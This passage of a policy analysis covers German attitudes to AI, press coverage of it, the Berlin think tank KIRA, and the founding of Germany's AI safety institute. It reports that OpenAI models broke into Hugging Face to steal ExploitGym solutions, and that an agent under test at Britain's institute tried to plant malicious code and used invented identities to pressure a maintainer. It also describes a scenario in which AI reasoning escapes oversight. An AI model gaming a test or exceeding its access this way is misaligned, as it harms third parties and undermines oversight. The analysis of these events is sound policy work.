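Discrimination, a central subject for Germany's digital-rights groups, came last among the nine worries. The 49% who cited "too much power" may have been thinking of a system that escapes human control or of an employer who lets software decide whom to hire, so the figure is not clear evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

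### What has changed over time

When Bitkom asked the same opportunity question a year earlier, 74% chose opportunity, according to its *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026). Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four points between two random samples of about 1,000 people, so the five-point fall is probably real, but small. The share who chose danger rose by four points, which is on the borderline of what chance could explain.

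Expectations about when AI will change society shifted more. The share who thought that AI was already changing society noticeably rose from 32% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, and the share who expected noticeable change in ten years at the earliest fell from 16% to 6%.

Other comparisons are invalid because the question changed. In Bitkom's figures, the share of Germans who use AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, then fell to 58% in 2026, when Bitkom asked about regular use instead. The drop is therefore not evidence that anyone stopped using AI.

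The same problem affects fears of catastrophe. In October 2020, 20% believed that machines would one day take over the world, according to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The "nearly half" of 2026 doesn't show that the fear has more than doubled, because those respondents said what they feared could happen, not what they believed would happen.

The longest survey series covers technology in general. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), from the German academy of engineering, acatech, finds that basic attitudes have been largely stable since 2017. Pessimism has not grown, though people have slightly less faith that technology can solve society's main problems. Any alarm about AI has therefore not spread to technology as a whole. People accept AI as a tool but not as something that makes decisions.

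### What the press writes about

German media have written much more about AI since ChatGPT appeared. *Wissenschaftskommunikation mit generativer KI*, from the German science communication organisation WiD, cites the Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, a research project on public opinion about AI, for this increase. But a count of articles does not show how much of the coverage was about economic opportunity, jobs, discrimination or catastrophic risk.

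To find out, researchers would have to sample coverage from named newspapers and broadcasters, have at least two people sort each article by subject, and check how often they agree. Some articles are hard to sort because they cover more than one subject. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), a business newspaper, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst at 75%. In the other 25% of cases, he expected systems more powerful than people and no way to control them, and he said that some in the industry put the risk of human extinction as high as 50%. A coder who records only the main subject may count this as a business story, while one who records every subject would count it under both business and AI risk. Coverage of *Europe 2031*, the scenario of Europe's decline, would be hard to sort for the same reason.

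### The Science Media Center and the OpenAI incident

The Science Media Center, a non-profit in Cologne, influences such coverage by requesting short statements from researchers when a scientific subject is in the news and sending them to journalists. The journalists can then quote an expert without having to find one before their deadline. The center also holds briefings, including the one on language models in August 2026.

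On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models had been working on a test called ExploitGym and correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. They combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems to take the solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI attributed this to the models being "hyperfocused" on the test (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

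The next day, Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). A day later, Science Media Center Germany sent out expert statements, including one from Maksym Andriushchenko of Tübingen, under a title that translates as "OpenAI model exploits vulnerability in test environment". It filed them under both IT security and artificial intelligence.

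The "went rogue" headline suggests a rebellion, although according to OpenAI the models were pursuing the goal they had been given. The Science Media Center's title omits the break-in at another company and makes the incident sound like a laboratory matter.

Early news reports relied heavily on OpenAI, which was both their main source and the company responsible. Outside researchers can tell journalists whether OpenAI's explanation is plausible and whether anything similar has happened before, but they could hardly have examined the systems within two days of the disclosure. The choice of experts also matters, because many newsrooms may quote the same few people, and security specialists may explain such an incident differently from alignment researchers.

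### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

AlgorithmWatch thinks journalists and politicians have taken up the AI industry's preferred subject, existential risk. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, which responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only they can control what they have built.

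Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, offers three main pieces of evidence. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. Earlier official documents on AI risk, such as a 2021 European Commission text, did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed.

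AlgorithmWatch's earlier position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), is more careful. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the main concern. They particularly criticise calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million "saves" a million lives on average, more than any hospital could, but the one in a million is a guess. They add that human rights violations can weaken democracies until they cannot deal with any large threat, a route to disaster that such calculations tend to neglect.

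This is a good objection to false precision, but we don't need to count a trillion future people to worry about extinction. A 1% risk to the eight billion people alive today would mean 80 million deaths on average. Any figure for the risk, including 1% or zero, would be a guess too.

Other researchers, including the Saarbrücken group that described indirect prompt injection, think present and future harms both need attention. On this view, a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. Russell's warning was inconvenient for the industry, because he also forecast that its investors will probably lose their money. The break-in at Hugging Face also makes present and future harms harder to separate, because a failure to control advanced models has already harmed another company.

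The two sides disagree less about whether the risks exist than about whether attention to one kind reduces attention to the other. A content analysis could test this if it reported the number of articles on each kind as well as its share. Suppose that newspapers published 100 articles on discrimination by AI and 10 on catastrophe in one year, and 150 and 200 a few years later. Discrimination's share of these articles would have fallen from 91% to 43%, even though newspapers had published more about it. Only a fall in the number or prominence of articles on discrimination would suggest that catastrophe had displaced it.

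Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent on AI safety research. To show that this took money away from work on discrimination, they would need evidence that the donors would otherwise have funded such work, or that other funders switched from it to AI safety.

Germany's record counts against the strongest version of AlgorithmWatch's argument. When the government opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, it cited innovation and competitiveness, not extinction. Executives warned of extinction that year, but by the end of it their companies faced stricter rules, because the AI Act had gained duties for the most capable models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The 2026 amendments fit the argument better, since they postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment, where discrimination is already a problem, but kept those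 for general-purpose models in place. However, pressure from manufacturers and the governments that supported them explains the amendments at least as well.

The companies' conduct would be the best evidence of their motives. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development, as epd reported. The comparison with tobacco will look weak if they support binding limits that cost them revenue. But if they continue at full speed and lobby against such limits, Kayser-Bril will have a much stronger case than the broken moratorium of 2023 provides.

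## KIRA, the Berlin think tank on AI risks

KIRA (*Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen*, or centre for AI risks and impacts) is a Berlin think tank that warns of catastrophe from AI. In 2023 it lobbied for binding duties on the companies that build the most capable models, although AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of catastrophe has helped the AI industry avoid rules. In the following years KIRA campaigned for a German AI safety institute, which the government decided in June 2026 to set up.

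### Three lobbyists and a few donors

Daniel Privitera founded KIRA and runs it as a non-profit company. Its June 2026 entry in the federal Lobbyregister lists Privitera, Anton Leicht and Philip Fox as people who lobby for it. Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy and advises European governments on AI policy, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*.

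An earlier Lobbyregister entry covers 2024, and the first covers March to December 2023. The register gives sums only as ranges, shown here in thousands of euros.

| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time lobbying posts | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Spending on lobbying | 20–30 | 40–50 | 110–120 |
| Total donations | 70–80 | 140–150 | 170–180 |
| GTR Foundation | 30–40 | 30–40 | 110–120 |
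| Reinhard Wiesemann | 10–20 | 50–60 | 30–40 |
| Other large donors | – | Joel Richard, 40–50 | Mercator Stiftung, 10–20 |

KIRA received €170,001 to €180,000 in donations in 2025, of which €110,001 to €120,000 came from the GTR Foundation. The foundation's share was between 61% and 71%, compared with at most 29% the year before. KIRA reported no public grants above €10,000 in any of the three periods. Its entries give the foundation's name and the amount, which show that KIRA depends heavily on one donor, but they don't include the donor's goals.

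The figures for 2023 look odd because two full-time posts for ten months would normally cost far more than €30,000. Either the staff earned very little or KIRA counted more of their time than it paid for. The dip in 2024 may reflect Privitera's work as lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Lobbying spending is a poor guide to political access. Aleph Alpha spent only slightly more on lobbying in 2023 than KIRA, but had a dozen meetings with ministers and state secretaries.

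### Strict rules for the strongest models

On 24 November 2023, six days after Germany, France and Italy proposed self-regulation for foundation models, Table.Media published an interview with Privitera headlined "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". Privitera argued that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules. KIRA wanted the law to place transparency and evaluation duties on the providers of general-purpose AI rather than on the businesses that use it.

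Such a law would have spared Aleph Alpha the expensive duties but, as AlgorithmWatch objected at the time, it would not have covered the harm that weaker models can do. KIRA's rule suits dangers that grow with a model's capabilities, such as help with weapons.

The final AI Act has roughly the structure KIRA wanted, but KIRA did not invent it. Both the Spanish draft and the European Commission's compromise came before the interview. KIRA then urged the German government to approve the deal in the Council, as did the far larger Copyright Initiative.

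Privitera probably had more influence on these rules after the law passed, as a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice.

### The campaign for a state institute

KIRA next aimed to give the German state its own AI expertise. In October 2024, Privitera and Leicht (2024) pointed out in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities and hiring top technical talent. They thought Germany, which would soon have to implement the AI Act, was showing far too little of this determination.

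Five months later, KIRA had a specific plan. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, proposed an institute with at most three tasks:

- spotting new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for politics;
- advising the federal government on AI and national security;
- carrying out technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security.

The article appeared in the trade newsletter Tagesspiegel Background on 17 March 2025, a few weeks before Friedrich Merz took office. KIRA sent it the same day to the Chancellery and the foreign, economics and digital ministries.

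Fox and Leicht argued that Germany could not rely on others. The American and British institutes might not share their findings in time, especially if these mainly concerned their own countries. Even if they did, someone in Berlin would have to be able to judge the information and act on it. The EU's AI Office could not take the place of a German institute because it has no mandate for national security. They also noted that Germany, nine other countries and the EU had recommended such institutes in 2024. By March 2025, Germany and Italy were the only ones of those countries still outside the international network of institutes.

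The argument about the AI Office is the strongest because it concerns a job that no other body was doing. Membership of a network is a weaker reason to spend tens of millions of euros a year, unless the members share results that Germany could not get otherwise.

The institute would have no regulatory powers. Fox and Leicht expected AI companies to cooperate more openly with an adviser than with an authority that might fine them, and they left enforcement of the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch 2026) describes the drawback of this approach in the British case. An institute without powers can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot make the company delay the release. If it criticises a company too harshly, it may lose access to the next model.

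KIRA proposed setting up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government. It cited the example of SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky projects and can decide faster than an ordinary authority. Fox and Leicht suggested a budget similar to the roughly €60 million a year that Britain planned to spend. Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2026) also lists demands for eventual access to classified material and an exemption from the *Besserstellungsverbot*. This rule bars bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want.

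### Scientists and industry make their own proposals

In March 2025, Fox and Leicht cited an open letter that well-known German AI scientists had published shortly before. Like KIRA, the scientists called for an institute. They complained that Germany still lacked a joint and coordinated approach while a "second wave" of institutes was emerging abroad.

In October 2025 researchers proposed a broader design, DAISI. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* names Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI among DAISI's seven developers, along with Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA. Baum wanted the institute to connect existing researchers, authorities, standards bodies, German industry and the leading AI companies, not to be "another centre" that would fragment the field further. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers also wanted it to cover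 privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

If a new model were good at finding software flaws and also rated women's job applications lower than men's, KIRA's proposed institute would investigate the first problem and leave the second to others, while DAISI could investigate both. A broad institute might notice problems that no existing authority covers. But with the same budget, it would have fewer people for the tests that only a specialised laboratory can run, and it would duplicate more of other bodies' work.

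Industry sided with KIRA. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from June, asks for a federally owned company with a pay exemption, eventual access to classified material and no regulatory powers. It explicitly excludes consumer protection, data protection, labour law and AI ethics from the institute's remit. Bitkom wanted more money than KIRA did, at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but only if the institute hired top specialists.

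The close resemblance suggests that Bitkom drew on KIRA's plan, which was fifteen months older. However, Bitkom's paper does not cite KIRA, and both organisations openly took Britain's institute as their model.

### What KIRA asked for and what it got

The National Security Council, a body of ministers under the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the institute. The table compares KIRA's demands with the situation at the end of August, as *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

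| KIRA's demand | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national institute | Decided |
| No regulatory powers | Adopted |
| A narrow focus on national security | A first phase on the security and safety of advanced models, then a broader remit |
| A clear separation from the Federal Network Agency | The agency supplies part of the institute's first capacity |
| A federally owned company | Undecided |
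| An exemption from the federal pay rule | Undecided |

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger named the British institute as the model, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The KIRA demands that the government met are also features of that institute. The government had not adopted KIRA's specifically German idea, a company modelled on SPRIND. The match between KIRA's plan and the decision is therefore weak evidence of KIRA's influence, because the government could have copied the same features from the British institute without knowing of KIRA.

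The decision came fifteen months after KIRA's paper, and the timing suggests another cause. In the meantime, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in its release. Wählisch writes that a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system drew wider attention to the question of an institute. Wildberger said the new institute should quickly test models such as Mythos.

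Others had also asked for an institute by then, including DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, in February 2026. The German AI Association submitted its own demand, Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), three weeks after the decision, so this demand can hardly have contributed to it.

Most plausibly, Mythos made the government act, and KIRA had helped prepare a plan the government could use. Officials who suddenly need a proposal tend to take one that already exists. Confirming this would require an internal draft that used KIRA's paper, or an official who remembered using it. KIRA may yet have a clearer effect on the legal form if the government chooses a federally owned company.

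### How many chips Germany needs

In September 2025 KIRA responded to the digital ministry's consultation on data centres with the study *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025). Monika Schnitzer, an economist in Munich, chairs the council of experts that assesses the German economy for the government. Her role gave the study more weight than a think tank of KIRA's size could have given it alone. KIRA also sent it to the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four other ministries.

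In the revised October edition of their study, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) estimate that Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. They set out three strategies for the end of 2028, measuring capacity in chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

| Strategy | H100 equivalents | Share of world capacity | Power needed | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some sectors | 850,000 | 0.4% | 0.8 GW | Low tens of billions of euros |
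| Use AI in all sectors | 3.4 million | 1.5% | 3.4 GW | Mid tens of billions |
| Also train German frontier models | 6 million | 2.7% | 5.9 GW | Low hundreds of billions |

The first two rows use Fox and colleagues' assumption that Germany will need about 4.3 million H100 equivalents to run AI and train specialised models. If Germany chose to cover 20% of that at home, it would need about 850,000, and if it chose to cover 80%, it would need about 3.4 million. Both numbers would halve if demand turned out to be half as large.

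All the projects known in autumn 2025 would bring Germany to at most 225,000, about a quarter of what even the least ambitious strategy requires. The study's figures imply a world total of roughly 220 million by then, which would put Germany's share at about 0.1%. That share is not strictly comparable with the current figure of just under 2%, because the current figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the world's supercomputer performance.

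The government replied with a more modest strategy, the digital ministry's (BMDS) *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, which aims to at least double Germany's data-centre capacity by 2030. That target covers all types of data centre, so it is not directly comparable with KIRA's count of AI chips.

The study is mostly about competitiveness and independence and has little to do with AI safety in the usual sense, though one of its six recommendations is to protect data centres better against sabotage and espionage. A German frontier model would also add a competitor to a race that many people who fear catastrophic risk want to slow down. Fox and colleagues answer that Germany could build such a model to its own standards of safety and values. It is much less certain that Germany would keep to those standards while trying to catch up with American companies.

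### Europe 2031

Fox also co-wrote *Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, with Daan Juijn, Judith Dada, Michiel Bakker and others. It is a story of nearly 20,000 words about a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously and a European who founds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. Its format follows the American scenario *AI 2027*. The team wrote in a personal capacity and mostly in their free time, and the Arq Foundation, where Juijn works, paid for things like the website and translation. KIRA did not publish the scenario, but all three of its registered lobbyists contributed. The acknowledgements credit Leicht with heavily shaping the storyline and thank Privitera for help and feedback.

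The story begins with real events in January 2025 and moves into fiction in August 2026. *Europe 2031* summarises the main turns:

- In 2027 a freely available model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware, which hits organisations that had switched to weaker European providers.
- In 2028 AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, and regulators lose their means of oversight.
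- In 2029 the United States rations access to the best models by country.
- In 2030 an American AI company buys up struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories.
- In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

The team do not call this a prediction, but use it to argue that Europe needs something other countries cannot do without, and that buying inferior European products to gain independence would make things worse. They recommend huge investment in data centres, partly with American companies, and a coalition with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. They also want easier rules for replacing and retraining workers, more industrial AI and robotics, and a positive vision of what AI could do for society.

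KIRA's study nine months earlier counted a data centre as "sovereign" only if a European organisation ran it, and treated German frontier models as a serious option. The scenario's team, by contrast, welcome American operators and think Europe can probably no longer compete in large language models. Fox worked on both, but with different co-authors.

One of the scenario's warnings soon seemed to come true. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reports that two days after the scenario was published, the US government told Anthropic to block foreign users from its newest model. This showed that the US government was able and willing to cut Europe off, but the interruption was brief, unlike the lasting rationing in the scenario. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

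Critics objected more to the proposed solution than to the description of the problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy America's huge data centres and autonomous models because of the safety consequences. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought that public investment alongside American companies would create a false sense of security. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe called it unfair to portray EU officials as out of touch.

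Juijn replied that few European firms can build data centres on the necessary scale. He added that Europe could cut the power to any data centre in Europe in an emergency, whoever owns it. But European hospitals and companies would probably be using the same machines, so cutting the power would hurt Europe too. The threat is believable only if Europe can run its most important services elsewhere.

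The complaint that the story neglects safety is partly fair. The team write that advanced AI could in the worst case lead to human extinction, and they support the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they say so in the questions and answers beside the story. They believe that only a strong Europe can reduce these risks. Their argument is weakest in assuming that Europe, after spending years and hundreds of billions of euros catching up, will want to slow anyone down, including itself.

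### Whether a group this small should have a say

KIRA has a handful of donors, no reported income from membership fees and fewer than three full-time lobbying posts. Bitkom, by contrast, represents more than 2,300 companies, and voters can remove politicians from office. A critic might reasonably ask why ministries should listen to three people whose largest donor is little known in Germany.

KIRA's size alone is a weak objection, because the merits of an argument about the AI Office's mandate don't depend on who makes it. KIRA also publishes its large donors, spending and demands, so critics don't have to guess at them. Government grants would not obviously be a better source of funding, since KIRA would then depend on the people it tries to persuade.

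A more serious problem is that the same few people appear in several roles. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report, helped to draft an EU code and directs a lobbying organisation. Fox worked on that report, the article about the institute, the computing study and *Europe 2031*. A minister who reads all of these may think several independent sources agree. This danger is limited because the report had many other contributors and contains no policy recommendations. KIRA could reduce it further by stating these connections whenever it cites the report in its lobbying.

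The second objection concerns the focus on national security. KIRA's register entry describes a future in which AI is "useful, safe and fair", but Fox and Leicht said they did not want the institute to study AI's effects on society in general, because a narrow focus would keep it able to act. There is also a legal reason, because national security is the one area that EU countries have kept largely for themselves. Discrimination by a recruitment tool, by contrast, falls under the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the relevant rules until December 2027, so for now the narrow design leaves a gap.

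The security argument also leaves out part of what worries KIRA. The three tasks of March 2025 concern threats to national security, and the article never mentions loss of control, which could happen without any enemy. Bitkom, an industry association, named loss of control as a core subject for the institute. KIRA may have thought that ministries would respond more readily to hackers and foreign powers, and the government's reaction to Mythos suggests that this was a good tactic. But an institute created because of cyberattacks may assign its best people to them, and KIRA would have to campaign again for work on the risk it was founded to address.

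## The German AI Safety and Security Institute and the authorities around it

The state institute that KIRA campaigned for began work in Berlin in the summer of 2026, using the resources of two existing authorities, one that protects computer systems and one that enforces the AI Act in Germany. Sharing their resources let the government start the institute within three months of deciding on it, but an AI company may not want to show an unreleased model to colleagues of the officials who enforce the Act.

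### The BSI and the Federal Network Agency

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cybersecurity authority. It advises public bodies and companies, issues warnings, and has its own enforcement powers. In July 2023, a few months after the Saarbrücken researchers described indirect prompt injection, the BSI warned the public about it and called it an intrinsic weakness of applications built on language models. Before the new institute existed, the BSI did most of the government's work of this kind, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026).

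The Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, is now also the central German authority for the AI Act under the KI-MIG, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. The AI Act applies directly, so the KI-MIG mainly settles which authorities enforce it and which help companies comply. The agency shares the work with several other authorities.

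The Bundestag was due to pass the KI-MIG on 11 June 2026, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, so Germany was more than ten months late. By the end of August 2026, Pralle and colleagues had described the agency as the centre of the Act's enforcement in Germany.

The European Commission remains responsible for the rules on general-purpose models, but the Federal Network Agency can ask it to use its powers when the agency's own supervision requires this.

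### From Seoul to Berlin

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, Germany endorsed a statement in which governments promised to support AI safety institutes and connect them with one another. The statement described the institutes' job as research, testing or guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems".

On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council decided to set up the German institute, often called DE-AISI. The goal was to assess how advanced models affect Germany's cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also mentions exchange with other countries and a review of laws for emergencies. Euro Security describes a second area of work, on risks from the systems themselves, such as unreliable results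 and unexpected behaviour.

The institute had no premises, so the interior and digital ministries started it as a "virtual" body formed by the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. In July the German and French governments agreed that the institute would cooperate with INESIA, its French counterpart, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. That month the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form. In early August a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly said that the virtual body was already working and in contact with French and British partners and the EU's AI Office.

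A Politico newsletter reported the choice of Berlin for the institute before the government announced it, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). The government made the announcement on 31 August without a photo call or ceremony, dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency handles safety more broadly. This split follows the two meanings of *Sicherheit*, security and safety. Together they examine the hacking abilities of leading models and, increasingly, the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. However, the Federal Network Agency's work on power grids and telephone networks gives it little experience with AI systems that escape human control.

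Progress since then has been slow. On 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and said only that it would build the institute up step by step, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The institute does not seem to have named a director, published a test of a model or announced an agreement with a developer.

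The budget for 2027 could make hiring harder. In November the governing parties tightened the targets for cutting jobs in the federal administration, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). The digital ministry is to get €1.52 billion, €72 million more than the government had proposed, the Bundestag reported a day later. An institute costing €75 million a year would take up about 5% of that budget if the ministry alone paid for it.

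### The British model

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants the institute to resemble Britain's AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023. The British figures in the table come from Bitkom and from Pralle and colleagues.

| | Britain | Germany, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million, about €76 million | No long-term plan, proposals of €60 million to at least €75 million |
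| Staff | More than 250 | No long-term plan, first capacity from two authorities |
| Pay | More competitive than in the rest of the civil service | Undecided |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, by agreement with developers | No agreement announced |
| Regulatory powers | None | None |
| Legal form | Part of the science and technology ministry | Undecided |

The British institute's budget is roughly €300,000 per employee, which covers equipment as well as salaries. At that rate, the €60 million that KIRA suggested would pay for about 200 people. The comparison is rough because the British institute also has priority access to the state's computers.

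Bitkom thinks people matter more than money. The British institute's predecessor hired a team of leading researchers in its first eleven weeks, with the help of the prime minister of the time. Bitkom therefore wants Germany to first appoint an internationally respected technical head, who would then choose the founding team. The government would release the money in stages as top specialists joined.

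This would protect taxpayers from paying for an expensive institute without expertise. But a researcher asked to leave a well-paid job will want to know that there is money for a team and computers. The government currently cannot tell candidates how large the team would be or who would employ it.

Britain's institute also made a serious mistake. In July 2026, according to Wählisch, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered the behaviour itself and made it public.

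Wählisch recommends that the German institute strictly limit what agents can reach, monitor them continuously and have an independent body review serious incidents. The BSI's experience should help with the first two. Independent review is harder to arrange because the BSI, normally an obvious choice to investigate a security failure, is one of the institute's parent organisations.

### Which risks and which models

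The National Security Council's decision seems to have dealt mainly with cybersecurity, which fits the preceding alarm over Claude Mythos. Most proposals from outside the government would add loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, much as in Britain. Bitkom also lists mass manipulation.

Starting with cyber risk has practical advantages. The BSI already has relevant specialists, and the results are fairly easy to check because a model either breaks into a test system or does not. Letting an amateur make a dangerous virus to test whether a model helps would be unsafe, so testers have to use harmless substitutes and ask biologists how much the results mean. The government would need to recruit those biologists well before the first such test, so it should decide before the second phase whether biology is part of the institute's job.

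In its broader second phase, the institute is also supposed to evaluate the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks, strengthen Germany's resilience, and pass security-relevant findings to business and civil society. Bitkom favours leaving subjects such as competitiveness and data centres to other parts of government, partly to help the institute resist political capture.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the same test can reveal both a risk and an opportunity. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws, and the institute can measure that ability for both purposes. But the institute would face a conflict if it also had to promote the technology. If it recommended a model to Germany's tax offices, for example, it would be embarrassed to report a dangerous flaw in that model a month later.

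The government must also decide which models the institute should examine. It could use the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Pralle and colleagues object that this would leave out specialised models that may be just as dangerous, such as "genome language models", which learn from genetic sequences and might help someone design a pathogen.

A hypothetical genome model shows how large this gap could be. If it had 10 billion parameters and learned from 5 trillion units of genetic code, the usual rule of thumb would give

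6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 operations

This is 3% of the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The model might not even count as general-purpose, because it does only one kind of task.

A very wide remit could lead the institute to spend its time on hundreds of specialised models and fall behind on the most capable ones. Pralle and colleagues recognise this risk and accept that the frontier is hard to define. They want a definition that does not depend on today's model architectures or exclude open models. A short list of dangerous abilities would probably work better than a list of model types. The institute could then examine any model that plausibly has one of those abilities, whatever its size.

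### Access to unreleased models

A model's developer can sometimes fix a dangerous ability or add safeguards before release, so early tests are more useful. But the German institute has no power to demand access to an unreleased model, so it has to persuade the developer to grant it.

Pralle and colleagues think the institute's parent authorities, the Federal Network Agency and the BSI, could make companies less willing to share confidential test results with it. A company may worry that the Federal Network Agency will use the results to ask the European Commission for enforcement. The BSI has enforcement powers too. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with both authorities, and nothing about a particular developer.

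That might work for a separate institute, but it makes little sense for the virtual one. As long as the institute is made up of capacity from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, the people who run the tests may work for the authorities that are not supposed to see the results. The government could separate the teams, their files and their managers within each authority. A company's lawyers would probably find a separate organisation more convincing, which is a good reason not to let the virtual phase last for years.

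However, independence from regulators does not guarantee access to new models, as Britain found in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before British testers saw them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month.

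On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it has no regulatory powers. If it can lose access because of a request from Washington, so can a German institute with no budget or reputation. German companies and officials have mostly debated how to win developers' trust, but the German government may also have to negotiate with the American one, which a technical institute cannot do for it.

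Regulatory power does not guarantee quick access either. The EU, whose AI Office enforces the rules for these models, waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The institute can do some useful work without anyone's permission. It can download open-weight models, remove their safeguards and test them on its own computers, and it can buy ordinary access to commercial models. This would not give the government any warning before a model's release. But publishing good tests would give the institute work to show developers, and Bitkom thinks research of this quality is one reason developers share models with Britain.

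### Pay and the case for a federal company

Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45% since 2023, according to an industry report by the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite. Rise has a commercial interest in the subject, but few people would dispute that AI companies pay more than German ministries.

This is why KIRA and Bitkom both want a federally owned company that is exempt from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, the federal pay rule. Public-sector pay agreements would not bind such a company in the same way as they bind an authority, but the pay rule could still apply without the exemption.

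SPRIND, the federal innovation agency that KIRA cited as an example, has its own law, passed in 2023. Section 5 lets SPRIND make exceptions to the pay rule on its own authority if there are compelling reasons. Lawmakers reasoned that an organisation in a competitive field must be able to negotiate quickly and make binding offers.

The law also gives SPRIND more freedom with its budget. Federal money normally has to be spent within the year, but SPRIND may carry over 30% of its annual federal allocation and use it for other approved purposes. Under the same rule, the AI institute could carry over €18 million of a €60 million budget. If a developer postponed a release from November to February, the institute could save the testing money instead of spending it on something less useful in December.

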